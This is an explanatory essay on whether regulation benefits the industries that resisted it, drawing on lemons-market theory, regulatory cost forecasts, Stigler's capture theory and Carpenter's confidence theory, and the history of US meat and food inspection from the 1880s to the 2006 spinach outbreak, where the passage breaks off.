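# When Regulation Has Helped the Industries It Constrained

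## How can a rule help the companies that fought it?

Regulation is the set of legal requirements that a government places on companies and enforces, such as a licence to sell a medicine, a duty to publish audited accounts, or a limit on what a factory releases into the air. Companies often oppose new requirements because meeting them costs money. Some economists see rules as protecting the public from harms that markets leave alone, while others see them as favours that industries win for themselves. Researchers have paid less attention to industries that fought a rule, lost, and may then have profited from it. People make this claim about food, medicines, share trading and computer networks. It now matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as governments decide what to require of them.

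The claim is that companies opposed a rule, a government imposed it anyway, and the companies ended up better off than they would have been without it. The last part is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. An industry that grew by 8 percent a year after a new law might have grown by 10 percent without it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) point out in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that even a calculation made years afterwards depends on the analyst's beliefs about what would have happened otherwise.

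Whether a rule leaves an industry better off also depends on whom you count. A rule can raise every firm's profits, or it can raise total profits while small firms close and only the large ones gain. Shareholders can gain while managers lose pay, perks or freedom, or the reverse. Judging a rule by asking the surviving firms about it misses the firms that closed and the ones that never opened.

A rule can produce a gain in four ways:

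- Trust: buyers who could not judge a product become willing to pay for it.
- Interoperability, the ability of different makers' products to work together. If one network has 90 customers and another has 10, connecting them raises the number of people a small-network customer can reach from 9 to 99, but a large-network customer's only from 89 to 99. The large firm has much less to gain, and it also gives up an advantage over its rival.
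- Avoided disaster: an accident that would have hurt the whole industry does not happen. This gain is the hardest to measure, since there is no event to look at.
- Protection from rivals: the rule keeps newcomers out or burdens competitors more heavily. Economists call the second tactic raising rivals' costs. Harrington and colleagues mention a possible case, the chemical maker du Pont, which accepted limits on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. It owned patents on several promising substitutes.

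Trust, interoperability and safety can leave customers better off too, but customers usually pay for the gains from protection, a difference that matters a great deal for policy.

### Trust and the lemons problem

The standard account of the trust gain comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the used-car trade as its example. Sellers know whether a car is sound and buyers do not, so good and bad cars must sell at one price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and average quality then falls further. The lemons problem is this loss of good products from a market where buyers cannot tell them from bad ones.

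Suppose a good unit is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while a bad unit is worth 20 and costs 10. Half of all units are good. Buyers compete, so the price rises to what they expect a unit to be worth, which is 60. Sellers of good units lose 10 on every sale at that price and stop selling. Buyers soon learn that only bad units remain, and the price drops to 20. If the government then inspects and labels every unit, at a cost of 5 to the seller, good units sell for 100 again.

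| 100 units, half of them good | Price | Good seller's profit per unit | Bad seller's profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot tell, everyone sells | 60 | −10 | 50 | 2,000 (does not last) |
| Good sellers have left | 20 | none | 10 | 500 |
| Inspection at 5 a unit | 100 or 20 | 25 | 5 | 1,500 |

Inspection triples the industry's profit compared with the collapsed market. But it halves the profit of the bad sellers, so they have good reason to fight it, and they may be the only sellers left when the law comes up for a vote.

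In Akerlof's own example, no cars are sold at all. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or less. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2 and is worth three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no one buys.

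In these examples, how much a rule helps an industry depends heavily on the market's condition beforehand. With the numbers above, good sellers stay in the market without a rule once 62.5 percent of units are good, because the average price then reaches 70. If 70 percent are good, inspection moves money from bad sellers to good ones, whose profit per unit rises from 6 to 25, but the industry's total profit falls from 2,400 to 1,900 because inspection costs 500.

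Good sellers might also buy their own inspection. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences among the institutions that develop to deal with uncertain quality. A brand works because disappointed customers can stop buying it. So the fair comparison for a compulsory rule is often a market with private remedies. The rule adds something only where those remedies are weak, for instance where buyers distrust an inspector whom the seller pays or where the defect shows up years later.

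Later theorists were also cautious. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland found that minimum quality standards raise overall welfare in only some markets, and that an industry that writes its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons markets are common but argued that their existence alone does not justify a minimum standard.

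### Ten firms and one reputation

Sometimes buyers cannot tell firms apart, or do not try. One airline's crash can put people off flying with the others. An industry's shared reputation is the trust that buyers place in it as a whole, which one firm's failure can damage. Akerlof had seen that when buyers judge by an average, firms have less incentive to provide good quality, because most of the reward goes to the group rather than to the firm that paid for it.

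In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, it costs a firm 5 to make its product safe, and each safe firm brings a benefit of 1 to every firm, itself included. A firm that acts alone pays 5 and gets back 1, so it loses 4, and no firm will move first. But if all ten act, each pays 5 and gets back 10, a profit of 5.

A voluntary pact does not solve this. If six firms sign, each member ends up with 1, while each of the four outsiders collects 6 and pays nothing. A member of a pact of any size gains 4 by quitting. A rule that binds all ten firms removes the option of quitting, so a firm could sensibly vote for a law requiring something it refuses to do on its own.

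If one company owned six of the ten firms, it would spend 30 on safety and receive 36, so it would act without a law. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) reaches a similar result in a formal model. Suppliers can find it worthwhile to set and enforce their own quality standards, but they have less incentive to do so as the group grows or its members become more expensive to monitor. A rule can also hurt the smallest firms. Suppose safety requires a laboratory that costs 12 regardless of how much a firm sells. The smallest firm pays 12 for a benefit of 10, so it loses from a rule that helps the other nine.

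### Why firms resist rules that could pay

Ordinary caution partly explains why companies oppose rules that could benefit them. The costs come early and are easy to calculate, while the gains come later and depend on other people. In the ten-firm example, a company that complies earns 5 if the government enforces the rule on everyone, and loses 4 if nobody else complies. It should support the rule only if it thinks the chance of real enforcement is above about 44 percent, and many sensible executives would put the chance lower.

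Managers may also oppose a rule that would help their company because they would personally lose from it. Suppose mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to publish information such as audited accounts, would add $100 million to a company's value by reassuring investors. A chief executive who owns 1 percent of the shares would gain $1 million. If disclosure also exposed and ended an arrangement worth $2 million to the chief executive, he or she would lose $1 million overall, and would tell the company's lobbyists to oppose the rule.

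A firm with a strong brand has a different reason to object. Buyers already trust its name enough to pay 100 for a good unit, so in the inspection example its earnings fall from 30 to 25 under the rule, and it faces competitors newly certified by the government as equally good. The firm is right to object, even if its industry would grow. Other firms wrongly believe they are in the same position, when customers do not distinguish them from the rest.

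A company may also accept a rule on its merits and still oppose it because the agency that enforces it will have a budget, a staff and a reason to write another. *Regulating American Industries* (Schneiberg and Bartley, 2001) describes how regulation, once in place, can bring outsiders into an industry's decisions, mobilise hostile groups and turn prices into a political issue.

Many fights over a rule concern its terms. Susan Dudley, a scholar of regulation, argues in ProMarket that once a rule looks inevitable, an industry works to get the version that suits it best. Carmakers endorsed tighter fuel-economy standards on the White House lawn in 2009, and Dudley suggests they did so to fend off differing state rules and foreign competitors. Lobbying against a bill is therefore weak evidence that a company opposed its principle, and the law that passed may already contain what the company wanted.

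Firms can also misjudge their customers. When Congress moved towards requiring seat belts in 1966, carmakers objected to the expense and feared that belts would make cars look dangerous. They also believed that safety did not sell, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation*. Carmakers later resisted air bags too, but demand for cars that had them grew as reports of saved lives spread.

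### What industries forecast and what they paid

Companies usually argue against a rule by predicting what they will spend to comply, and several of these predictions turned out to be far too high. Before the United States limited the emissions that cause acid rain, a study for the electricity industry estimated that the limits would initially cost customers $5.5 billion a year. Pew cites a 2003 government review that found the cost was $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion. Carmakers said an air bag would add about $800 to a car, and it added about $300.

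Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges collected a dozen examples for The American Prospect in 1997. One concerned vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. A consultant to the US workplace safety agency said that a fairly loose exposure limit would cost two branches of the industry a total of $109 million a year, and that a limit of one part per million could not be met. A Firestone plastics executive spoke of a "collision course with economic disaster". The agency set the limit at one part per million anyway. A later study estimated the total cost at about $20 million a year, and PVC prices rose by about 6 percent.

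Goodstein and Hodges mainly credit innovation when compliance costs less than forecast. Forecasters assume that firms will add equipment to existing processes, but firms facing a real deadline look for something cheaper. The chemical industry expected to pay $350,000 a plant to control benzene, but it substituted other chemicals and paid almost nothing. The Porter hypothesis goes further and holds that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive. Goodstein and Hodges also note a large exception for cleaning up existing pollution, which tends to cost more than forecast. In 1972 the US government estimated that sewage treatment needed $12.6 billion, but spending between 1972 and 1981 exceeded $160 billion.

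Lists like these overstate the case, since an author who looks for striking errors will find them. Nothing on Pew's list cost more than industry had predicted. Its figures for catalytic converters compare two forecasts, $860 from the carmakers and $288 from the National Academy of Sciences in 1972, and do not include the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues criticize some of Goodstein and Hodges's cases for the same reason.

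Harrington and colleagues excluded industry forecasts and checked regulators' cost forecasts for 25 rules, counting any within 25 percent as accurate. Regulators overestimated total cost for 12 rules and underestimated it for 6. Much of the overestimation occurred because rules cut less pollution than regulators expected, which lowered both their costs and their benefits. US environmental and workplace agencies overestimated and underestimated cost per unit about equally often.

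Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, doubts that the evidence shows a bias in regulators' cost forecasts. Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, notes that a 2005 government review of 40 rules found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Because costs are usually modest but occasionally very high, an unbiased forecast of the average will be too high most of the time. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also suggest a bias where none exists. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the right forecast is 100, yet the ratio averages 1.33. In a regression on 18 rules, Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased, but the sample was small and the individual errors were huge, with ratios of forecast to actual cost from 0.2 to 11.

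More recent reviews give limited support to the view that regulators overestimate costs. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) calls the earlier evidence of overestimation "largely suggestive". In nearly 70 percent of cases in its own sample of 13 environmental rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than the government had expected.

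Regulators' cost forecasts are inaccurate but not clearly biased, while industry's tend to be too high. Simpson cites a study by Hodges of twelve rules in which every estimate exceeded the later cost, and eleven were more than double it. Some of this overestimation is strategic, and some is probably sincere, because a firm has little reason to look for a cheaper solution until it has to.

A rule that costs less than the industry predicted can still lose it money. If compliance costs 2 when the industry predicted 20, the industry gains only if trust, interoperability, safety or protection brings in more than 2. But overestimating the cost can make a profitable rule look harmful. In the lemons example, good sellers return to the market as long as inspection costs less than 30 a unit. An industry that predicts a cost of 35 will say, and may believe, that inspection would destroy it.

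### Capture or confidence

There are two competing explanations for why a regulated industry might prosper. The older comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The article is the starting point for most discussion of regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it governs at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.

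Governments have a power to coerce that no company has, and an industry can use it to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more to an industry than cash, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Industries can win these benefits because a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not.

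Stigler's evidence is mostly from transport, banking and oil. He notes that the US airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana limited lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, to 7,000 pounds of cargo, half the limit for lorries that served only one. Dudley adds that flights between states, which the regulator controlled, cost much more per mile than unregulated flights within a state.

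Stigler's theory describes rules that industries wanted, and a company that fought a rule apparently did not acquire it. Stigler treated burdensome rules as exceptions. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. Schneiberg and Bartley found direct evidence against the simplest version of the theory when they studied the American states that began to regulate fire insurance prices between 1906 and 1930. States were more likely to do so where farmers and small businesses had the political strength to challenge big companies, and the insurers' own interest in controlling the market did not explain the pattern. Yet the laws also benefited insurers by giving official backing to the private associations through which they already organised their market.

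Incumbents, the firms already established when a rule arrives, can benefit without having planned to. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, argues that rules with real safety benefits can still favour large firms, which spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, gives Peltzman's example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, whose administrative costs led many smaller banks to exit. But rules can also favour small firms. Stigler found that when the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent, since small firms have votes and sympathy.

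The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers the main alternative. In *Confidence Games* (2010), Carpenter argues that regulation "creates the very possibility of marketplaces", because people will not buy what they have no reason to trust. The argument centres on what Carpenter calls approval regulation, in which a seller must submit a product, usually with test results, and a regulator decides whether to allow its sale. The standard example is premarket approval of medicines. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) turns this into a formal model. In the model, approval raises confidence because the required experiments produce information that sellers might not otherwise supply, and because the regulator keeps the worst products off the market. Customers are then more willing to buy even products they have not tried.

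The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that the experiments are unbiased and that buyers can see them. If the industry controls the regulator, the regulator's approval is worth little, at least once buyers find out. Until then, the industry can profit from unwarranted confidence in its products. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket (2021) that it might be time to retire the word "capture". That seems too strong, given the airlines, but people do use the word for any rule that an industry ends up liking.

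Keeping competitors out raises prices, and building trust may too, so sales volume helps to tell the two theories apart. Customers buy less if a rule works by keeping competitors out and more if it works by building trust, as when good units return to the lemons market. A rule can do both, in which case volume shows only which effect was larger.

### Measuring gains with share prices

Economists often look for a quicker answer in the stock market. An event study tests how share prices move around the date of some news, such as a new law. The researcher first uses a long stretch of ordinary trading days to estimate how each share normally moves with the market:

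*expected return = a + b × market return*

Here *a* is the share's usual drift and *b* its sensitivity to the market. The researcher subtracts this expected return from the actual return on the day of the news to get the abnormal return, the part that general market movements don't explain. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.2 and the market falls by 1 percent, the share is expected to fall by 1.2 percent. If it actually falls by 3.2 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent, a loss of $200 million for a company worth $10 billion. Averaging over all the affected companies, and often over several days, reduces the noise from unrelated news. The researcher then tests whether the average is larger than chance would normally produce.

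Share prices are useful evidence here because investors have money at stake and no need to posture. If executives warn that a law will ruin their companies and the shares rise when it passes, either the executives were bluffing or they or the investors misjudged the law.

Using share prices to measure a law's effect has limits. Laws rarely come as a surprise. If investors already thought passage 75 percent likely, the vote moves the price by only a quarter of the full effect, so a 2 percent fall on the day implies an 8 percent loss overall, and the researcher has to guess the 75 percent. Other news may arrive in the same week. When a law covers every listed company, the market return includes the law's effect, so subtracting that return removes the effect being studied. This is one reason for the interest in the 1964 US extension of disclosure duties, which covered some traded companies and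 left others' duties unchanged. The price also reflects only what investors expected that day. They can make the same mistake as the managers, and a gain that took ten years to appear would then show up as a loss.

Share prices also show only how shareholders fared, not what managers lost or customers paid, and a rise is consistent with both Stigler's explanation and Carpenter's. Comparing large firms with small ones gives some hint of which explanation applies, but only among companies with traded shares. This leaves out start-ups that gave up because of the rule.

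## Did food safety rules help the producers who resisted them?

The food industry has some of the oldest cases of producers who opposed inspection and later valued it. Few of the early firms had widely traded shares, so the evidence comes mostly from exports, prices, profits and the number of firms that survived.

### Europe shuts out American pork

In the 1870s three small Chicago pork firms, Armour, Swift and Morris, began to grow into the largest meat companies in the United States. They slaughtered animals on production lines and shipped the meat in refrigerated railway wagons, and critics called them the Beef Trust. American meat exports rose from $21 million in 1870 to $134 million in 1881, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024). Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, and writes as a critic of regulation, but takes these figures from a standard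 statistical reference work.

European governments then began to ban American pork because of trichinae, small roundworms in pig muscle that can kill people who eat the meat raw or underdone. Spiekermann (2010), in *Dangerous Meat?*, reports 8,500 documented cases of infection and 513 deaths in Germany before 1880. Many Germans would not give up raw ham and sausage, so the authorities relied on examining pork under the microscope, and about 25,000 inspectors were doing this work by 1880. Italy, Hungary and Austria banned American pork in 1879. Germany banned most kinds in June 1880 and extended the ban to ham and bacon in 1883.

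The health worry was real. German inspectors found trichinae in about 4 percent of American pork products, and several American experts put the rate as high as 8 percent. But German hogs had about as many worms as American ones, and fewer than five Americans a year died of the disease, since Americans cooked their pork. American newspapers concluded that the ban was a favour to Prussian landowners. American Heritage's *Beef, Pork, And History*, a magazine account of a 1989 study by the historians Suellen Hoy and Walter Nugent, accepts the German health case but adds that Chancellor Bismarck was also happy to please farmers. The motive mattered to the packers because an inspection certificate can ease fears of disease but won't persuade a government that simply wants to keep foreign meat out.

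American exports fell to $69 million in 1882 and $59 million in 1889. As early as 1878, American diplomats had recommended a strict examination before shipment, but it seemed too expensive. According to Newman, the packers also feared that accepting federal inspectors would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe.

The meatpackers changed their minds slowly. In 1883 Philip Armour invited a government scientist to inspect hogs at his plant, and in 1884 a lobbyist for the packers proposed a voluntary scheme that they would pay for themselves. That same year they fought the creation of the Bureau of Animal Industry, a federal agency for controlling livestock disease. By 1889 they also faced opposition at home. Local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures that year to require that inspectors see out-of-state animals alive, which would have kept out beef slaughtered in Chicago. A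 federal inspection stamp paid for by taxpayers now looked attractive to the packers.

The meatpackers still fought over the terms. The Senate's 1890 bill required inspection at the port of export and required salted meat to have spent sixty days in salt. Armour's lobbyist persuaded Congress to allow inspection at the Chicago plants, and to require inspection of salted meat only where the importing country demanded it. Congress passed this version in August 1890. Germany rejected it because it did not cover carcasses. In March 1891 Congress passed a stronger law, under which inspectors examined animals for export before and after slaughter, and firms selling meat across state lines could ask for inspection. Germany lifted its ban that September.

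The packers' rivals had also wanted inspection. Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1991) traces the 1891 law partly to local slaughterhouses that were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef, and to farmers who sold their animals to the big packers. These groups hoped the law would restrain the packers, but it gave the packers an official seal.

### What brought the exports back?

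American meat exports reached $114 million in 1900, almost double the 1889 figure. Inspection is the obvious explanation. Germany's order admitted only pork with an American certificate. Denmark lifted its own ban within days of that order, on 8 September 1891, according to a note in the State Department's published correspondence. Newman reports that inspected products sold for an eighth to a quarter of a cent more than others.

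Tariff bargaining is the main rival explanation. American Foreign Relations' *Reciprocity* describes how the McKinley Tariff of October 1890 let sugar into the United States duty-free but allowed the president to restore the duty for any country whose own duties on American goods seemed unjust. Germany exported a lot of beet sugar, and Jeremiah Rusk, the US agriculture secretary, had suggested using this power against the pork ban. The Ann Arbor Register's *Our Hog's Ahead*, a news report of September 1891, said the threat had probably had some influence.

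The order of events does not show whether better inspection or the sugar threat persuaded Germany to admit American pork. Germany rejected the weak inspection law of August 1890, which suggests that the quality of inspection mattered. But the sugar threat came only in October, so by 1891 Germany faced both better inspection and a new threat. Meat was also scarce in Germany, and several cities had petitioned their government to let American pork in.

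Inspection alone could not keep a market open. In 1894 Congress left German sugar facing an extra duty, and Germany banned American cattle and fresh beef after finding a case of Texas fever, a cattle disease that does not harm people. Spiekermann considers the sugar trade the main reason for the ban. *Germany Waits On Congress*, a newspaper report from Washington that December, described officials as anxious about what Germany would do if Congress kept the duty. There had been earlier signs that trade interests also mattered in France. In June 1891 Wharton, in *Mr. Wharton to Mr. Reid*, passed on a letter from Rusk, who wanted France to end its ban because of the new inspection law. The same letter noted that French deputies were already debating higher duties on meat.

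A third possibility is that trade in general was improving. The American business cycle is a poor explanation. Harrison told Congress in his *Fourth Annual Message* in December 1892 that the country had never been so prosperous, but a financial panic struck five months later and a long depression followed. The growth of all American exports is harder to dismiss. The table compares Newman's meat figures with rounded official totals for American goods exports.

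| Year | Meat exports | All goods exports | Meat's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881 | $134 million | $900 million | 15% |
| 1889 | $59 million | $740 million | 8% |
| 1900 | $114 million | $1,390 million | 8% |

Meat exports only kept pace with other American exports and never regained their old share. This is weak evidence that inspection brought a large gain, but it does not rule out a moderate one, because American factories were exporting much more by 1900 and meat's share might otherwise have fallen.

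The fall in exports is also difficult to interpret. Almost all of it came between 1881 and 1882. The bans were partly responsible, but a drought in 1881 had also cut the American corn crop by roughly 30 percent, which made hogs scarce. After 1882, falling prices made the decline look larger in dollars than it was. Newman notes that retail meat prices in the United States fell by 6 to 8 percent a year from 1883 to 1889. If export prices fell as fast, they dropped by about a third, and the $59 million of exports in 1889 contained more meat than the $69 million in 1882. Germany had also been buying less American meat since the mid-1870s, well before its ban.

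Inspection, along with the sugar threat, probably helped reopen several European markets and accounted for some unknown part of the recovery. The German gain was short-lived. German local authorities began re-inspecting some American pork in 1892 and charged importers for it. In 1900 the German parliament passed a meat law whose expensive and impractical requirements closed the market after 1903.

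The stamp also gave more assurance than the inspection justified, because microscopic examination could not find every infected carcass. In Germany, which had more than 30,000 trained inspectors, over 30 percent of trichinosis cases came from meat that professionals had already examined. The US government gave up its own microscopic inspection between 1902 and 1907, and American Heritage quotes the agriculture secretary's conclusion that a reliable inspection for trichinae was "not possible". Carpenter's model of approval assumes that the tests are sound, but American pork got back into Germany partly because of an unreliable test.

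The law also cost the packers money, because they bore the loss when inspectors condemned an animal, while small rivals without inspectors did not. They responded by secretly selling condemned meat at home, until Congress made it an offence in 1895 to sell such meat across state lines.

### *The Jungle* and the fight over who pays

In February 1906 the socialist writer Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about workers in Chicago's meat plants. He wanted readers to care about the workers, but they were more disturbed by the passages on diseased animals, rats and spoiled sausage. More than a million people had read the book by the end of the year, and meat sales fell.

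Investigators disagreed about how much of Sinclair's account was true. The Bureau of Animal Industry accused him of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact". President Theodore Roosevelt sent two other officials, Charles Neill and James Reynolds, who described rotten wooden tables and workers spitting on floors where they put meat. Newman points out that neither man knew the industry and that Sinclair had visited the plants only three times. But the bureau had been inspecting those plants for fifteen years, so its report was partly a defence of its own work.

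Customers reacted before they knew which firms were to blame, so the scandal hurt the whole industry's reputation. James Wadsworth, a rancher and congressman from New York, complained that the book had been "most costly to my foreign trade".

Albert Beveridge, a senator from Indiana, drafted a bill that required strict inspection of meat sold abroad or across state lines, let the agriculture department set sanitary standards, and charged the packers for the inspectors. The Senate passed it in May. The packers turned to Wadsworth and William Lorimer, a Chicago congressman. The two men controlled the House agriculture committee and drafted a replacement that put the cost of inspection back on taxpayers.

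Thomas Wilson, general manager of Morris, spoke for the big packers at the committee's hearings. He defended the state of the plants, said good inspection was to the packers' advantage, and said they had "no objection" to more inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". But he complained that firms without inspectors had "a tremendous advantage", because they paid nothing for inspection and never lost a carcass to condemnation. He wanted Congress to bring them under the same rules. The Senate gave way in June, and the Meat Inspection Act became law with compulsory inspection, federal sanitary standards and public funding. Armour announced that nobody in the country would support the law more heartily.

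The big packers therefore resisted a particular bill and the charges it imposed much more than inspection. They valued the stamp they already had, but a scandal had just made it worth less. A stricter, publicly funded law could restore the stamp's value and would also apply to their competitors.

### Who gained from the 1906 meat law?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers had welcomed regulation because it burdened their many small competitors, and that they wanted the government to enforce a cartel. Newman agrees that they welcomed regulation for this reason but argues that they never asked for a cartel. In Newman's account, they were defending themselves against rivals, reformers and politicians, and they succeeded by turning a hostile bill into a privilege for large firms.

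Newman gives evidence that the rules harmed small packers. The agriculture department decided which plants received inspectors, and when it judged a plant too small to justify one, the plant had to stop selling across state lines. Smaller firms also had to rebuild. George McCarthy, a packer, testified in 1910 that the law required separate machinery for jobs that one machine had done before. By the trade's count, the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to more than 9 percent over the same years. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919.

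These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Newman acknowledges that the department inspected more plants after the law, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of interstate packing unless many of the 923 were tiny or went back to selling within their own state. Armour's 1906 profit is a low starting point because that was the year of the scandal. The packers' share in 1919 reflects huge wartime orders, and by 1929 it had dropped to 58 percent, lower than in 1908. If the law created a barrier, new refrigerated lorries and grocery chains that bought directly from small packers were enough to overcome it.

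Newman also repeats an industry estimate that the law raised meat prices by 3 to 5 cents a pound, about a quarter of the price. But the packers had an interest in blaming the law for expensive meat, and livestock had been scarce for several years, which may also have raised prices. Data on how much meat Americans bought would help to separate the effects of protection from those of trust, but Newman relies on prices, profits and numbers of firms instead.

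Exports don't suggest that the 1906 law increased trust. They fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914 and rose again only when European governments began buying for the war. Newman blames *The Jungle* for the fall, but a novel seems unlikely to have caused an eight-year decline, particularly when Germany had already closed its market and Argentina was taking over the British beef trade. Anyone who credits the 1891 law with the recovery of the 1890s has to explain why the much stronger 1906 law did not help exports.

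The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode offer a public-interest account in *Arresting Contagion* (2015). Animal disease spreads between farms and across state borders, so an owner who controls it also protects neighbours who pay nothing, and too few owners will do so voluntarily. A federal agency can require all of them to act. The strongest example is bovine tuberculosis, which people caught from infected milk and meat. Spiekermann estimates that it killed up to several thousand people a year, most of them babies and toddlers. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Bureau of Animal Industry led a campaign against the disease and compensated owners for the cattle destroyed. Newman accepts that the campaign reduced the disease but argues that home freezers and slaughterhouses closer to the farm would have reduced the danger anyway. Those changes may eventually have made meat safer, but they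 would not have protected children who drank raw milk in 1920.

Both accounts can be true, because a law can make food safer and still favour the firms that rewrote it. The available evidence suggests that the big packers benefited from the 1906 law and smaller ones paid for much of it, but a gain to the whole industry is unproven.

### The pure food law and its disappointed backers

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in the same month as the meat law. It banned interstate trade in food and medicines that were falsely labelled or adulterated, meaning cheapened with inferior ingredients. Buyers could not detect most of this themselves. In an overview of American food and drug regulation for an economic history website, the economist Marc Law explains that brands work when customers can judge a food's quality after eating it, but work badly for qualities they cannot judge even then,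 such as whether maple syrup contains glucose.

Businesses wanted the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 more than they had wanted meat inspection, but each trade wanted a different version. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes their competing interests. Makers of straight whiskey hoped the law would hurt cheaper blended whiskey, and makers of cream of tartar baking powder hoped it would hurt rivals who used alum. Doctors wanted controls on patent medicines, the secret-recipe remedies that competed with their services. Large food companies wanted one national law in place of dozens of state laws. These groups blocked each other's bills for more than a decade.

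Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes, one in 1903 on whether to consider an earlier bill and one in 1906 on the act itself, to test which groups influenced senators. Other things equal, a senator from a straight-whiskey state was about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes in both votes. In 1903, each extra dollar of patent-medicine output per head in a state lowered the chance of a yes vote by about 14 points. By 1906 that effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, while the strength of the local women's temperance movement had become a significant predictor of support. Between the two votes, *Collier's* magazine published a series of articles exposing patent medicines, which made it politically riskier for senators to defend them.

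The businesses that had lobbied for the act did not get what they expected. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who first enforced it, favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, but he resigned in 1912 after much controversy, and career officials with no close ties to those trades took over. The act put few restrictions on new competitors, so its backers had no lasting protection from cheaper products.

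The patent-medicine makers had fought hardest against the law, but it had little effect on them for decades. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

Most of the companies that did gain had not asked for the law. The enforcing agency was small and often lost in court, so it persuaded firms to comply by offering technical advice and certificates of quality. Under a later amendment, Gulf coast shrimp packers could stamp their cans to show that the agency, by then called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had supervised production. Law and Libecap find that enforcement succeeded only where the industry also stood to gain. Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit fits the lobbying over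 the law much better than it fits the law's effects.

### *E. coli* in ground beef

After 1906, federal meat inspectors examined carcasses mainly by sight, touch and smell, which do not reveal bacteria. In early 1993, the restaurant chain Jack in the Box served hamburgers made from beef that had passed federal inspection. The hamburgers infected more than 700 people with *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can destroy the kidneys, and four children died.

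On 29 September 1994 Michael Taylor, the head of the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, told a meat industry convention that the agency would treat raw ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7 as adulterated, making it illegal to sell. The agency planned to test about 5,000 samples in the first year. Meat and grocery trade groups sued, objecting that the agency had skipped the usual public consultation and that the bacterium was harmless in properly cooked meat. American officials had said much the same about trichinae in the 1880s. A federal judge in Texas rejected the cooking argument in December, partly because many Americans considered a rare hamburger to be properly cooked.

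Illness did fall, though not immediately. The share of the agency's ground-beef samples that tested positive fell from 0.86 percent in 2000 to 0.17 percent in 2004. In 2004 the US disease-surveillance network recorded an infection rate for the strain 42 percent lower than in 1996–98. Most of the drop in positive samples came after 2002, when ConAgra recalled about 19 million pounds of beef and the agency ordered plants to reassess their safety plans. The network also found large falls in illness from several other bacteria that the 1994 decision did not cover, so the decision was only partly responsible for the strain's decline.

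The evidence that the rules increased demand is weak. Beef demand in the United States fell for almost two decades until about 1998, then partly recovered. The timing fits the popularity of high-protein diets as well as it fits the food-safety explanation. Nicholas Piggott and Thomas Marsh, in *Does Food Safety Information Impact U.S. Meat Demand?* (2004), found that news about food safety had a small average effect on how much meat Americans bought. Prominent scares had larger but brief effects. If a scare reduces sales for only a few months, preventing one would avoid those losses but is unlikely to raise demand permanently.

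The avoided losses can still be large for individual firms, which pay for recalls and lawsuits. Some large buyers did not wait for the government to act. Jack in the Box began demanding tests from its suppliers after the outbreak, and a customer of that size could get much of the benefit of a rule by contract. In 2011 the agency extended the ban to six related strains, and the main meat trade association objected that the cost would be high and the health benefit small. After seventeen years under the first ban, the packers apparently did not expect to gain from extending it.

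### Spinach growers bind themselves

On 14 September 2006 the FDA warned Americans not to eat bagged fresh spinach. A strain of *E. coli* linked to the spinach made about 200 people ill in 26 states and killed three. Investigators eventually traced the outbreak to a single field in California, but for several days shops across the country had no fresh spinach to sell from any grower.

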